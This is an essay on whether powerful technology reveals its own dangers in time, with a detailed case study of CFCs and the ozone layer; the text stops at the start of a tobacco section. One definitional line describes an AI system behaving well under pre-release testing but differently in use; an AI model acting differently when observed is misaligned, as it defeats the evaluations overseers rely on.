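# Does powerful technology reveal its own dangers? The argument tested on ozone, tobacco, lead, climate, weapons, chemicals and AI

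## The argument, its critics and what would count as a test

Some optimists about technological risk argue that technological progress brings knowledge of its own dangers. They start from a real pattern. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, turned out to destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and the lead compounds that stopped engine knock in cars turned out to be highly toxic. Scientists discovered both dangers using theories and instruments that earlier generations lacked. These optimists conclude that the science behind powerful technology also lets people discover its harms, and that a more capable civilisation will know more about the consequences of what it makes.

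Whether this is true affects how dangerous it is to speed up science. If knowledge of dangers grows along with power, a society that speeds up its science also gains some protection from the risks this creates. But if that knowledge tends to come late or by luck, speeding up could cause harm to build up faster than anyone notices it.

### The argument in steps

A *hazard*, in what follows, is a way in which a technology can cause serious harm, whether or not anyone knows of it yet. With that word in place the argument runs like this:

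1. The theories, instruments and methods that let people build a powerful technology also let people calculate or measure what it does to bodies and to the environment.
2. So as a society becomes more capable it finds hazards more readily, at least as fast as it creates new ones.
3. It finds them early, before they have done most of the harm they could do.
4. People who know of a hazard act to reduce it.
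5. Therefore growing capability does not, on balance, leave a society more exposed to harm from its own technology.

Steps 1 and 2 claim that capability produces knowledge. Step 3 is about timing, and step 4 is about response. Each of these three claims can hold while the others fail, so it is a mistake to treat them as one, as people often do. For example, a doctor may reach the right diagnosis too late to save the patient, and a smoker may know exactly what cigarettes do and keep smoking.

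This report tests the knowledge claim and the timing claim on eight cases, from the ozone layer to AI. The response claim is a separate subject, mostly about politics and money. It matters here only where a failure to act slowed or distorted the discovery of a danger, for instance where a manufacturer kept its test results from the people who could have interpreted them.

### Two optimists

The astronomer Carl Sagan presented the most attractive version of the knowledge claim. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) observed that science had recently uncovered three possible global catastrophes: the loss of the ozone layer, greenhouse warming, and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the Earth after a nuclear war. He wrote that all three discoveries had strong ties to the exploration of other planets.

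Sagan's explanation was that people who know only one planet cannot tell which of its features any planet must have and which could be different. Other worlds show what happens with too much of one ingredient or too little of another. They also let scientists check their tools. Programmers adjust a climate model until it reproduces the Earth's present climate, so its success there proves little about a much warmer Earth. If the same physics also predicts the climates of Venus and Mars, there is more reason to trust it. Studying other planets also trains scientists, and Sagan knew many who had begun with the atmospheres of other worlds and went on to make practical discoveries about this one. The ozone calculation itself drew on reaction rates that chemists had measured partly because Venus has chlorine in its air.

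Sagan's examples are good evidence that a broad and curious scientific culture finds hazards, including those of industries it has nothing to do with. This is a weaker claim than step 1, because the examples don't show that the skill needed to make a thing brings knowledge of what the thing does. The people who knew how to make refrigerants did not find their hazard. Sagan himself stressed that two university chemists discovered the threat to the ozone layer while following their own interests, and that the manufacturer DuPont, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Defense did not. Nuclear winter fits the optimistic picture even less well, since the governments of five countries overlooked it when they decided to accumulate well over 60,000 nuclear weapons.

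Sagan's list also favours successes, which naturally came to mind because he was arguing that planetary exploration is worth paying for and belonged to the group of five that first calculated nuclear winter. More importantly, a list of discovered hazards cannot include undiscovered ones. Sagan acknowledged that there may be global catastrophes "still to be uncovered", and bet that planetary scientists would play a central part in uncovering them.

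David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for work on quantum computation, defends a much broader optimism in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he defined it for the science journalist Horgan as the proposition that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and added that reason and science can supply what is missing. Deutsch means this first as an account of why things go wrong and only second as an expectation about the future. The reasoning is roughly that if the laws of physics permit an improvement, only not knowing how can stop people from ever making it. Plague, famine, an approaching asteroid and a poisonous product are then all problems that somebody with enough knowledge could solve.

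Deutsch then argues against making caution a policy. Deutsch attacks a strong form of the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid anything they do not know to be safe. Deutsch objects that this treats existing ways of life as safe, when they may have unknown dangers too. Most past civilisations perished. Deutsch thinks that virtually all of them could have survived with a little more knowledge of farming, hygiene, defence or government, and that very few would have gained from being more suspicious of novelty. On this view, caution would have harmed them if it slowed the growth of knowledge. In a radio conversation that Jordan (2012) transcribed as *2011-08-29 David Deutsch radio interview on KERA's "Think" with Krys Boyd*, Deutsch added the example of modern humans' extinct cousins, who on this account died out while living sustainably.

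This supports less of the five-step argument than one might expect. Deutsch's fallen civilisations lacked the knowledge to solve problems they could often see clearly, such as drought or an invading army. They are not examples of societies that invented something, spread it everywhere and then had to find out what it did. The principle that evils come from ignorance is also compatible with any delay in discovering a harm. If a product kills people for fifty years before anyone works out why, the principle still holds, because those people died for lack of knowledge.

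Deutsch does not hold the timing claim. In the interview that Jordan transcribed, he said that people must build up knowledge and wealth to handle unforeseen problems when they discover them, and "recover from disasters that we fail to foresee". When a listener suggested that humanity might run out of time, Deutsch agreed that an asteroid could arrive before the knowledge needed to stop it, and concluded that progress has to be rapid. That seems right for asteroids, because progress does not make them arrive sooner. It is less clearly right for hazards that progress itself creates, because faster progress also brings those sooner. The outcome then depends on whether faster progress speeds up the creation of hazards more than their discovery.

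Recovery from a disaster also requires that some people survive it. Deutsch criticises the cosmologist Martin Rees, who recalled in *The Energy Challenge* (2007) that he had guessed civilisation had only a 50 percent chance of reaching 2100 without a disastrous setback. Deutsch argues that such forecasts tend to be too gloomy because they project known dangers forward and leave out remedies that are still unknown. In 1798, for example, Thomas Malthus correctly predicted that population would grow, but he did not foresee that food production would grow faster, because that growth depended on discoveries nobody had yet made. This is a strong point, but such forecasts also leave out unknown dangers, which could make them too optimistic.

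### Reasons to expect the knowledge to come late

The philosopher Hans Jonas rejected the timing claim outright. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that older ethics did not need forecasting because human action had a short reach. A person of good will could see more or less what an act would soon do to people nearby, and nobody blamed that person for remote effects. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and far into the future. Many are irreversible, and they accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions unlike those its predecessors learned from, and past experience stops being a guide. Jonas's main example was the vulnerability of nature, which nobody suspected until it showed itself "in damage already done". He concluded that predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act", and that we have a duty to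 admit this ignorance as well as to reduce it.

Jonas later turned the diagnosis into a rule that no action may ever put the existence of humanity as a whole at stake. The review *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books quotes the rule from the 1984 English edition of his main book on the subject. He paired the rule with a "heuristics of fear", which roughly means giving the bad forecast more weight than the good one when nobody can tell which is right.

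Optimists have a good reply. Jonas finds present foresight inadequate to present power, but it looks superb next to the foresight of earlier centuries. Before modern science, people knew far less about what was killing them, and much of the harm went unnoticed or was put down to fate. In the same conversation with Boyd, Deutsch called the cleaner past a myth, because clear rivers were little comfort to people dying of cholera. Deutsch also cited London's smog, which people accepted as part of the scenery without considering that humans could undo it. A lengthening list of known hazards may therefore mean either that technology has become more dangerous or that people have become better at noticing its dangers.

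Jonas had already offered an answer of sorts in the 1972 essay, writing that the short arm of human power did not call for a long arm of prediction. A medieval town could know nothing about the dangers of its tannery and still poison only one river. The amount of ignorance has surely fallen, but it may matter less than the amount relative to the reach of human power, and neither side measures that. Jonas says that prediction falls behind but never says by how much. A delay of two years and a delay of seventy would both fit that claim, but they would call for very different policies.

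The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives one mechanism for the delay between developing a technology and discovering its dangers, even if the same science is behind both. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, he writes that many inventions have a "narrow epistemic base", meaning that they work before anyone understands why. An inventor who finds a useful substance by trial and error has no theory from which to calculate its side effects. Mokyr calls the results "bite-back", a term he borrows from the writer Edward Tenner, and his examples include leaded petrol, CFCs, asbestos and the insecticide DDT.

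The same is true of the Haber-Bosch process of 1912, which makes ammonia for fertiliser out of nitrogen from the air. By 2000, according to Mokyr's Bocconi essay, half the nutrients in the world's crops depended on it. Much later, people discovered that nitrates running off the fields feed huge blooms of algae and leave dead zones in coastal waters. This case suggests that Mokyr's explanation is incomplete. A chemist can understand perfectly how to make ammonia without knowing anything about algae. Knowing why an invention works is different from knowing what else it will do, which may belong to a science that barely exists when the invention appears. Sagan's planetary scientists happened to fill this gap in step 1.

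Mokyr still does not side with Jonas, and recommends more progress with better institutions around it. Humans "learn, adapt, and correct", Mokyr writes, and fixing technology with more technology has worked more often than not, though a fix may cause new problems. But Mokyr thinks nobody has the theory to estimate a range of outcomes for recent inventions such as AI and mRNA technology, as experts can at least do for dangers such as climate change.

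Delay would matter less if people could easily correct mistakes whenever they found them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that they usually can't. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the passage that made him famous. While a technology is young and people could still change it, they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." By then factories, jobs and habits have grown up around it. Collingridge still thought some control was possible. To prepare for unforeseen harms, he advised keeping several options open, preferring many small installations to a few enormous ones, and choosing technologies that people can correct when they turn out badly.

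The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the strongest version wrong. One reason, which bears directly on the knowledge claim, is that a new technology can have old hazards. Most hazards arise through energy, combustion, materials and waste, which scientists already understand. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements", the article says. On this account, hazards that work through a familiar mechanism should be discovered quickly. Hazards should take longer to discover when the mechanism is new, when the harm depends on how people behave, or when the technology is so general that nobody can say what it is for.

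The article's other surprise is nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest instance of the dilemma. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Coal-fired power stations in the United States killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, although coal smoke was a very familiar hazard. Engineers still find rare failures in complicated nuclear plants hard to predict, but nuclear power has a good record because they expected to be wrong and built in several layers of protection. So a society can sometimes protect itself from a hazard it cannot describe in detail, provided it is frightened enough beforehand. More often, regulation lags and then catches up, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts as success only if nature is forgiving and does not collapse suddenly in the meantime.

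### Measuring the delay

We need more precise terms than "early" and "late", and an invented example makes them easier to remember. Suppose that in 2000 builders everywhere start fixing kitchen worktops with a new glue. Its vapour damages the liver, but only after someone has breathed it for ten years. The first people fall ill in 2010. In 2016 a doctor assembles sound evidence that the glue causes the illness, and in 2021 manufacturers replace it.

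| Term | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A way in which a technology can cause serious harm, whether or not anyone knows of it yet | The effect of the vapour on the liver, from the first day |
| Detection lag | The time from a technology's first wide use to the first sound evidence of its hazard | 2000 to 2016: sixteen years |
| Response lag | The time from that first sound evidence to measures that reduce the harm | 2016 to 2021: five years |
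| Latency | The time between exposure and visible harm, set by biology or physics and not by the speed of research | Ten years |
| Foresight | Finding a hazard by theory, calculation or test before anyone is exposed to it | A chemist tests the vapour on liver cells in 1999 |
| Discovery after exposure | Finding a hazard from harm or contamination that already exists | What the doctor did |
| Undiscovered stock | The number of hazards in use at a given time that nobody has yet identified | In 2010, the glue plus anything else in the house that nobody has caught |
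| Irreversible harm | Harm that nobody can undo once the hazard is known, up to the loss of those who would have learned from it | Livers past repair, and deaths |

The *evaluation gap* is the difference between what tests of an AI system show before release and how the system behaves in use. Similarly, a learner may drive carefully beside an examiner and badly the week after.

In the example, ten of the sixteen years were latency and six were detection lag. As long as the evidence consisted of sick people, even a much quicker doctor could have saved at most those six years. To save more, someone had to predict the hazard, or detect the vapour or an early trace of it in the body before illness set in. Recognising a hazard sooner from sick people and finding it before anyone falls ill therefore differ greatly in value, and an optimist about AI-driven research has to say which of the two it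 will speed up.

Four questions then apply to every case:

- Who found the hazard? It makes a difference whether the finders worked on the technology itself, as step 1 suggests, or in some unrelated field, and whether anyone had asked them to look.
- With what tools? If the instrument or theory came out of the same advances as the technology, the knowledge claim gains. If it had existed for decades and nobody had used it, the obstacle was something other than a lack of capability.
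- How long after the technology spread? This is the detection lag, and where the record allows, how much of it was latency.
- How much harm had the hazard done by then, and how much of that was irreversible?

Short detection lags, tools that developed alongside the technology and little harm by the time of discovery would all support the optimists. Jonas would expect people to learn mainly from damage. The most telling result would be lags that shrink from the older cases to the newer ones, since the argument is that a more capable society finds hazards sooner. That is also the easiest result to get by accident. Nobody in 2026 can record a detection lag longer than 26 years for a product that went on sale in 2000, and if that product causes a disease with a forty-year latency, the first patients will not fall ill until 2040.

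## The ozone layer: a danger found by chemists who were not looking for it

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 percent of it lies between 10 and 50 kilometres above the ground, mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that would otherwise cause far more sunburn and skin cancer. Even where ozone is most concentrated, it makes up only about one in 100,000 molecules of air. Optimists like to cite the discovery that CFCs destroy ozone, and with good reason, because two chemists worked this out before anyone had measured any damage. It is less encouraging that the chemists were not looking for a danger when they found it.

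### A safe gas

In the 1920s refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, began looking in 1928 for a gas that would neither burn nor poison anyone, and soon settled on CFCs. In 1930 he demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and blowing out a candle. Commercial production began around then, and after the Second World War manufacturers also put CFCs into spray cans and foams. By the early 1970s about a million tons a year were escaping into the air.

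Midgley tested for known dangers. CFCs are almost harmless to breathe in small amounts, and they replaced more dangerous gases. They are safe in a kitchen because they react with hardly anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and no test on a refrigerator could have shown why that mattered.

The first clue came from the electron capture detector, an instrument unrelated to refrigeration that James Lovelock, an independent British chemist, had invented in 1957. A weak radioactive source inside it keeps a small current of electrons flowing through a stream of gas. Molecules containing chlorine readily absorb electrons, so even a trace of them lowers the current. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, described how Lovelock first used the detector to find CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, in the air near his home in western Ireland. In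 1971 he took it on the research ship *Shackleton* from England to Antarctica and found the gas in every sample. The concentration in the northern hemisphere was only about 70 parts per trillion, but when Lovelock multiplied such figures by the size of the atmosphere, the total was close to all the CFC-11 ever manufactured.

Lovelock and two colleagues published these measurements in *Nature* in 1973. They thought the gas might be useful for tracking the movement of air and judged that it posed "no conceivable hazard". That was a sensible judgment about the toxicity of an inert gas at 70 parts per trillion, but it was wrong about the hazard. Lovelock had not asked where the gas would end up. A lack of capability in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the mistake, since he had the best instrument in the world for measuring the gas and had just shown that CFC-11 was building up.

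### The calculation

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, did ask what happened to CFC-11 after its release. He had spent his career studying radioactive substances with money from the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1973 he added a study of CFC-11 to his yearly proposal. The commission agreed, provided he paid for it out of the funding for his other work. Mario Molina, who joined the group later that year, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. By Rowland's account, neither had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

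They first considered how the lower atmosphere normally cleans itself. CFC-11 is colourless, so it does not absorb visible light and fall apart as some molecules do. It also does not dissolve in rain. Nearly all molecules with carbon-hydrogen bonds react with oxygen compounds in the air, but CFC-11 has no such bonds. The remaining possibility was ultraviolet light. Laboratory studies had shown that CFC-11 absorbs it at wavelengths below 220 nanometres, then breaks up and releases chlorine.

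Oxygen and ozone absorb sunlight of that kind before it reaches the ground. A CFC molecule therefore stays intact and harmless until it drifts above most of the ozone, roughly 25 or 30 kilometres up. Only a tiny share of the molecules are that high at any one time, so an average one survives for decades. Molina and Rowland calculated a lifetime of 40 to 55 years for CFC-11, or up to 75 on other assumptions, and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12.

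They next worked out what the chlorine would do. At that height a chlorine atom is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, its main alternative, and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. This produces ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine atom to start again. Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. CFC-11 carries three chlorine atoms, so by that estimate one kilogram of it eventually destroys roughly 100 tonnes of ozone. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, but the added chlorine reduces how much there is at any time. A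 question of purely scientific interest had become a global problem, because a million tons of CFCs were going into the air each year.

When Molina and Rowland published in *Nature* in 1974, nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere, so their account of where CFCs break up was a prediction. In 1975 two groups sent up balloons carrying empty containers that opened at set heights, and found that the concentration of CFC-11 fell with altitude as predicted. Twenty years later the measured lifetimes were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, both within the ranges estimated in the 1970s.

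The detection lag was thus about 44 years from first production, or perhaps 25 from the time when spray cans made CFCs a mass product. The case combines discovery after exposure with foresight, because contamination prompted the question but chemists answered it from theory before any harm was visible. It is hard to say how much earlier someone could have found the danger. Chemists had known since the 1930s that chlorine breaks down ozone in a laboratory vessel, and the basic theory of how sunlight makes ozone dates from 1930. A curious chemist in 1960 could probably have done a rough version of the calculation, but had no particular reason to start.

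Manufacturers also showed some curiosity. In 1972 DuPont invited other producers to help pay for research into what happened to CFCs in the environment. But this was more than forty years after the first sales, and outsiders found the answer first.

### Whether Venus helped

Sagan gave the study of Venus some of the credit for the discovery. Rowland's Nobel lecture retraces the discovery step by step without mentioning Venus. Rowland says that chemists had already measured in the laboratory how fast chlorine reacts with the main gases of the stratosphere. Some of them may have done so with Venus in mind, so Sagan could still be right, but the lecture doesn't support his claim.

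Rowland does acknowledge debts to earlier research on the ozone layer. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chain of two reactions by which chlorine destroys ozone earlier in 1973, while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. They drew on work on nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone by a similar chain. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had described that chain in 1970, and in 1971 Harold Johnston warned that the exhaust of supersonic airliners could set it off. The US Department of Transportation then paid for a large study of the stratosphere. So when Molina and Rowland needed information about chemistry at 30 kilometres, researchers worried about aircraft had recently gathered a good deal of it.

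Sagan also said that Michael McElroy's group at Harvard could confirm the result quickly because it already had the chlorine chemistry of Venus in its computers. That seems fair about the confirmation, but the discovery seems to have come more from worries about aircraft and rockets. This still fits Sagan's broader point about a curious scientific culture.

### The hole over Antarctica

For a decade after 1974, estimates of the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer rose and fell as chemists improved their measurements of reaction rates. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual global ozone loss of about 16 percent. In 1984 it projected a loss of only 2 to 4 percent, so on the best available theory CFCs looked less dangerous than they had for years.

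Then in May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay was vanishing every spring. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. In the 1960s the October average at Halley Bay was 300 to 320 units. It began to fall in the late 1970s, and in 1984 it was below 200.

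The instrument, designed in the 1920s, compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone partly absorbs and one that it barely affects. The ratio gives the amount of ozone. Britain had set up the station for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, long before anyone suspected CFCs. The discovery was possible because people kept taking the same measurement in the same place for 27 years. Shigeru Chubachi had reported low values from the Japanese station Syowa in 1984, but he had only about a year of readings and could not show a change.

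Atmospheric scientists considered several explanations. Winds might have changed and brought in air with less ozone, or a natural chemical cycle might have shifted. A few pointed to the unusual cold that came with the losses, until it turned out that the cold followed the loss of ozone, which normally warms the air by absorbing sunlight. Farman's group had blamed CFCs from the start, because ozone had fallen as CFC levels rose. But the reactions in the 1974 paper could not explain a loss this large at this height. The lower stratosphere over the pole has very few free oxygen atoms, so the second of the two reactions hardly happens there. Most of the chlorine there was also thought to be held in two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂).

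The modellers had included only reactions between gases, and the missing chemistry happens on the surface of ice clouds. In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps the air in darkness until it cools to about −80°C and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud, which removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again. When the sun returns in spring it splits the chlorine molecules (Cl₂) into atoms, and these attack ozone. So much chlorine monoxide builds up that its molecules begin to react with each other, and a different chain takes over that needs no loose oxygen atoms:

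2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Altogether this turns two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen, and both chlorine atoms are free to start over.

Expeditions in 1986 and 1987 settled the question. Susan Solomon led two of them to the American base at McMurdo, where ground instruments detected large amounts of chlorine monoxide at the heights where ozone was disappearing. The most persuasive evidence came from a high-flying research aircraft flying from southern Chile. On 23 August 1987, its instruments detected plenty of chlorine monoxide inside the vortex but nearly normal ozone, since the sun had been back for only a few days. By 16 September, about two thirds of the ozone inside the vortex had gone. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, and as the plane crossed in and out of it, ozone fell wherever chlorine monoxide rose.

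This episode supports both sides of the wider argument. Scientists were able to firmly establish the cause of an unexplained anomaly in a little over two years because they knew from the 1974 theory which molecule to look for. But that theory had not led anyone to expect a hole, and until the ozone had gone, nobody connected the earlier findings that would help explain it. A satellite team had published sightings of the polar clouds in 1982, and in 1984 Rowland and a colleague had presented work on chlorine nitrate that bore on the missing reactions.

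Something similar happened in the north, where losses affected far more people. In 1985 the standard statistical analyses found no significant decline over the northern hemisphere. Rowland and Neil Harris then went back to the records of Arosa in the Swiss Alps, which start in 1931, and analysed each month of the year separately. Ozone there varies much more in late winter than in autumn, so combining the months had made a decline harder to detect. Several autumn and winter months showed less ozone after 1970 than before. An international panel then confirmed winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. Rowland reported that by 1995 the northern temperate zone had lost nearly 10 percent of its ozone in winter and spring and 5 percent in summer and autumn.

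How much harm this had done by the time of the discovery is hard to establish, because nobody had kept well-calibrated measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground over several decades to serve as a baseline. Later readings give some idea of how an ozone hole affects ultraviolet levels. In 1991–92, with half the ozone, the South Pole received 150 percent more of the ultraviolet that damages DNA most. On one day in October 1993, the Palmer station in Antarctica received 25 percent more of it than San Diego did on its worst day of the year.

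### The satellite that saw the hole first

A popular version of this story, a favorite of statistics teachers, exaggerates what happened. It adds that a NASA satellite had been recording the hole for years, and that a computer program threw the readings away because they looked impossible.

The satellite Nimbus 7 had carried an ozone-measuring instrument since 1978. Its processing software marked values below 180 Dobson units as suspect, because nobody had ever seen ozone that low, but it kept the data. In 1984 the NASA scientists Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters and their colleagues noticed that the marked values for October 1983 clustered over Antarctica. The ground station at the South Pole had reported about 300 units for the same period, so they suspected their own instrument, but the station's figures were wrong. The NASA group had prepared a paper on the low values for an August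 1985 conference in Prague when Farman's article appeared in May of that year. The satellite data then quickly showed that the hole covered the whole south polar region. Rowland's lecture includes satellite maps for October 1979 and October 1983, which could not exist if the software had deleted the readings.

So the software delayed the discovery by months, or perhaps a year or two, mostly because of an unlucky comparison with a faulty report. Farman had hesitated as well. He suspected his ageing instrument and waited for a replacement to give the same result, and it puzzled him that NASA had reported nothing. I would not call either group careless. Absurd readings usually come from broken instruments, and people would soon stop listening to a team that announced every one. But a new kind of hazard also produces absurd readings at first, and better instruments alone aren't enough to distinguish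 a hazard from a fault.

### If it had been bromine

Crutzen (1995), who shared that year's Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, that ozone loss could have been much worse. Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine and destroys ozone through similar chain reactions, but it does roughly 60 times as much damage per atom. The compounds that lock up chlorine for most of the year hold bromine only weakly, so much more of it is active at any time, and it can be released without polar clouds. Crutzen argued that if industry had happened to use bromine instead of chlorine in refrigerants and spray cans, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, in the 1970s. Chemists at that time probably lacked the knowledge to identify the cause and the techniques to make the crucial measurements.

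One can object that this was never likely, since bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, and many of its compounds break up before they reach the stratosphere. But some are stable enough to get there. Manufacturers sold bromine-containing gases called halons for fire extinguishers, and the ozone treaty later had to cover them too. In any case, nobody in 1930 chose chlorine over bromine to protect the ozone layer. The discovery looks well timed partly because the chemistry of chlorine allowed several decades in which to make it.

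The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required countries to halve CFC production, and later revisions required them to phase it out. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated what would have happened if production of ozone-destroying gases had instead grown by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060 the summer sunlight that burns skin more than doubles in strength at northern mid-latitudes. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays roughly constant until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. People monitoring only the tropics would have had almost no warning of this collapse.

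A simulation that runs to 2065 assumes that governments would do nothing for eighty years while ozone disappeared. That seems too pessimistic, so the simulation describes an upper limit on the damage. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated what the treaty had already achieved. They found that without it, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and a deep hole would have formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

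Neither model isolates the value of the 1974 calculation. Farman's group would presumably have found the hole in 1985 without it, since they were measuring ozone anyway. But the early warning led to bans on CFC spray cans in the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway in the late 1970s, and chemists already suspected CFCs when the hole appeared. Without the warning, the world might have spent the late 1980s arguing about whether Antarctic weather had caused the hole while emissions grew.

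### Catching a cheat from the air

By 2010 countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11 for nearly all uses, and their reports suggested that they had. The amount of the gas in the atmosphere should then have fallen slightly faster over time, as leaks from old refrigerators and foams dwindled. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. The slowdown implied that global emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

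Locating the source required stations downwind of it. Matthew Rigby and colleagues used one in South Korea and one on a Japanese island, where the air carried occasional bursts of CFC-11. They ran weather models backwards from each burst and traced much of the gas to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had visited Chinese factories and found several using the gas to make insulating foam. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

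This is about as well as hazard detection has ever worked. The findings were published five or six years after the cheating began, and ozone recovery suffered little. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because scientists knew exactly which molecule to look for and how fast it ought to decline, so they could notice even a small departure from the expected curve. They were also lucky that monitoring stations were close enough to locate the source of some of the extra CFC-11. Large parts of the world have no station close enough to do this, and nobody has fully accounted for the rest.

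### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty is working. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the 2022 edition of the four-yearly scientific assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere long after production stops, and a molecule of CFC-11 lasts half a century on average.

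The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that one or two years of data are little evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. According to NOAA (2026), it reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, and the ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units a month later. The hole grew so large because the waves of air that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September, which left a larger area cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions. Newman estimated that the same weather would have made the hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still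 held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

Scientists have also found a weakness in the treaty. It exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products, because its drafters expected only 0.5 percent to escape and production to fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports an April 2026 study that found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes. At current rates, this would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Recovery would otherwise come in about 2066, so the study must have used a stricter benchmark than the one behind WMO's 2040, and the length of the delay is the more useful number. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment had already reported higher feedstock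 emissions than expected. But the exemption is nearly forty years old, and people could have checked the estimate behind it much sooner.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), used as replacements for CFCs, contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to limit them. The emissions that countries report for one of these gases, HFC-23, still don't match atmospheric measurements. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that member countries meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked for more analysis and encouraged each other to share measurements voluntarily.

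They could not agree on a proposal to fill gaps in the monitoring network with new stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the Global South. It stalled on questions such as how host countries would run the stations. Meanwhile, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing ground stations that track the recovery. This is a bad time to lose them, since measurements from a ground station revealed the hole and ground stations were later used to locate the illegal CFC-11. Success probably makes such work harder to fund, because decades of unremarkable readings look like a waste of money until they reveal a problem.

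Scientists now examine some hazards to the ozone layer in advance. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is the home page of the new assessment. The executive summary is out, and the full text is due at the end of the year. The assessment's subjects include stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles at high altitude. No country does this on a large scale, so this time scientists are studying the side effects before the technology is widely used.

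Stolarski and Cicerone were studying rocket exhaust when they worked out the chlorine chain in 1973. The space industry is now growing much faster than anyone can assess its effects on the atmosphere, according to the AIRL Working Group's *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (2026). The group, whose members come from universities, research institutes, government agencies and space organisations, says that these effects remain poorly understood and that satellites are launched ten times as often as they were a decade ago. Rockets release soot and gases directly into the middle and upper atmosphere, and old satellites leave metal particles there when they burn up. Engineers now design satellites to disintegrate completely so that debris doesn't hit anyone on the ground, but this leaves more metal in the air.

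## Tobacco: how epidemiology found a harm that takes decades to appear

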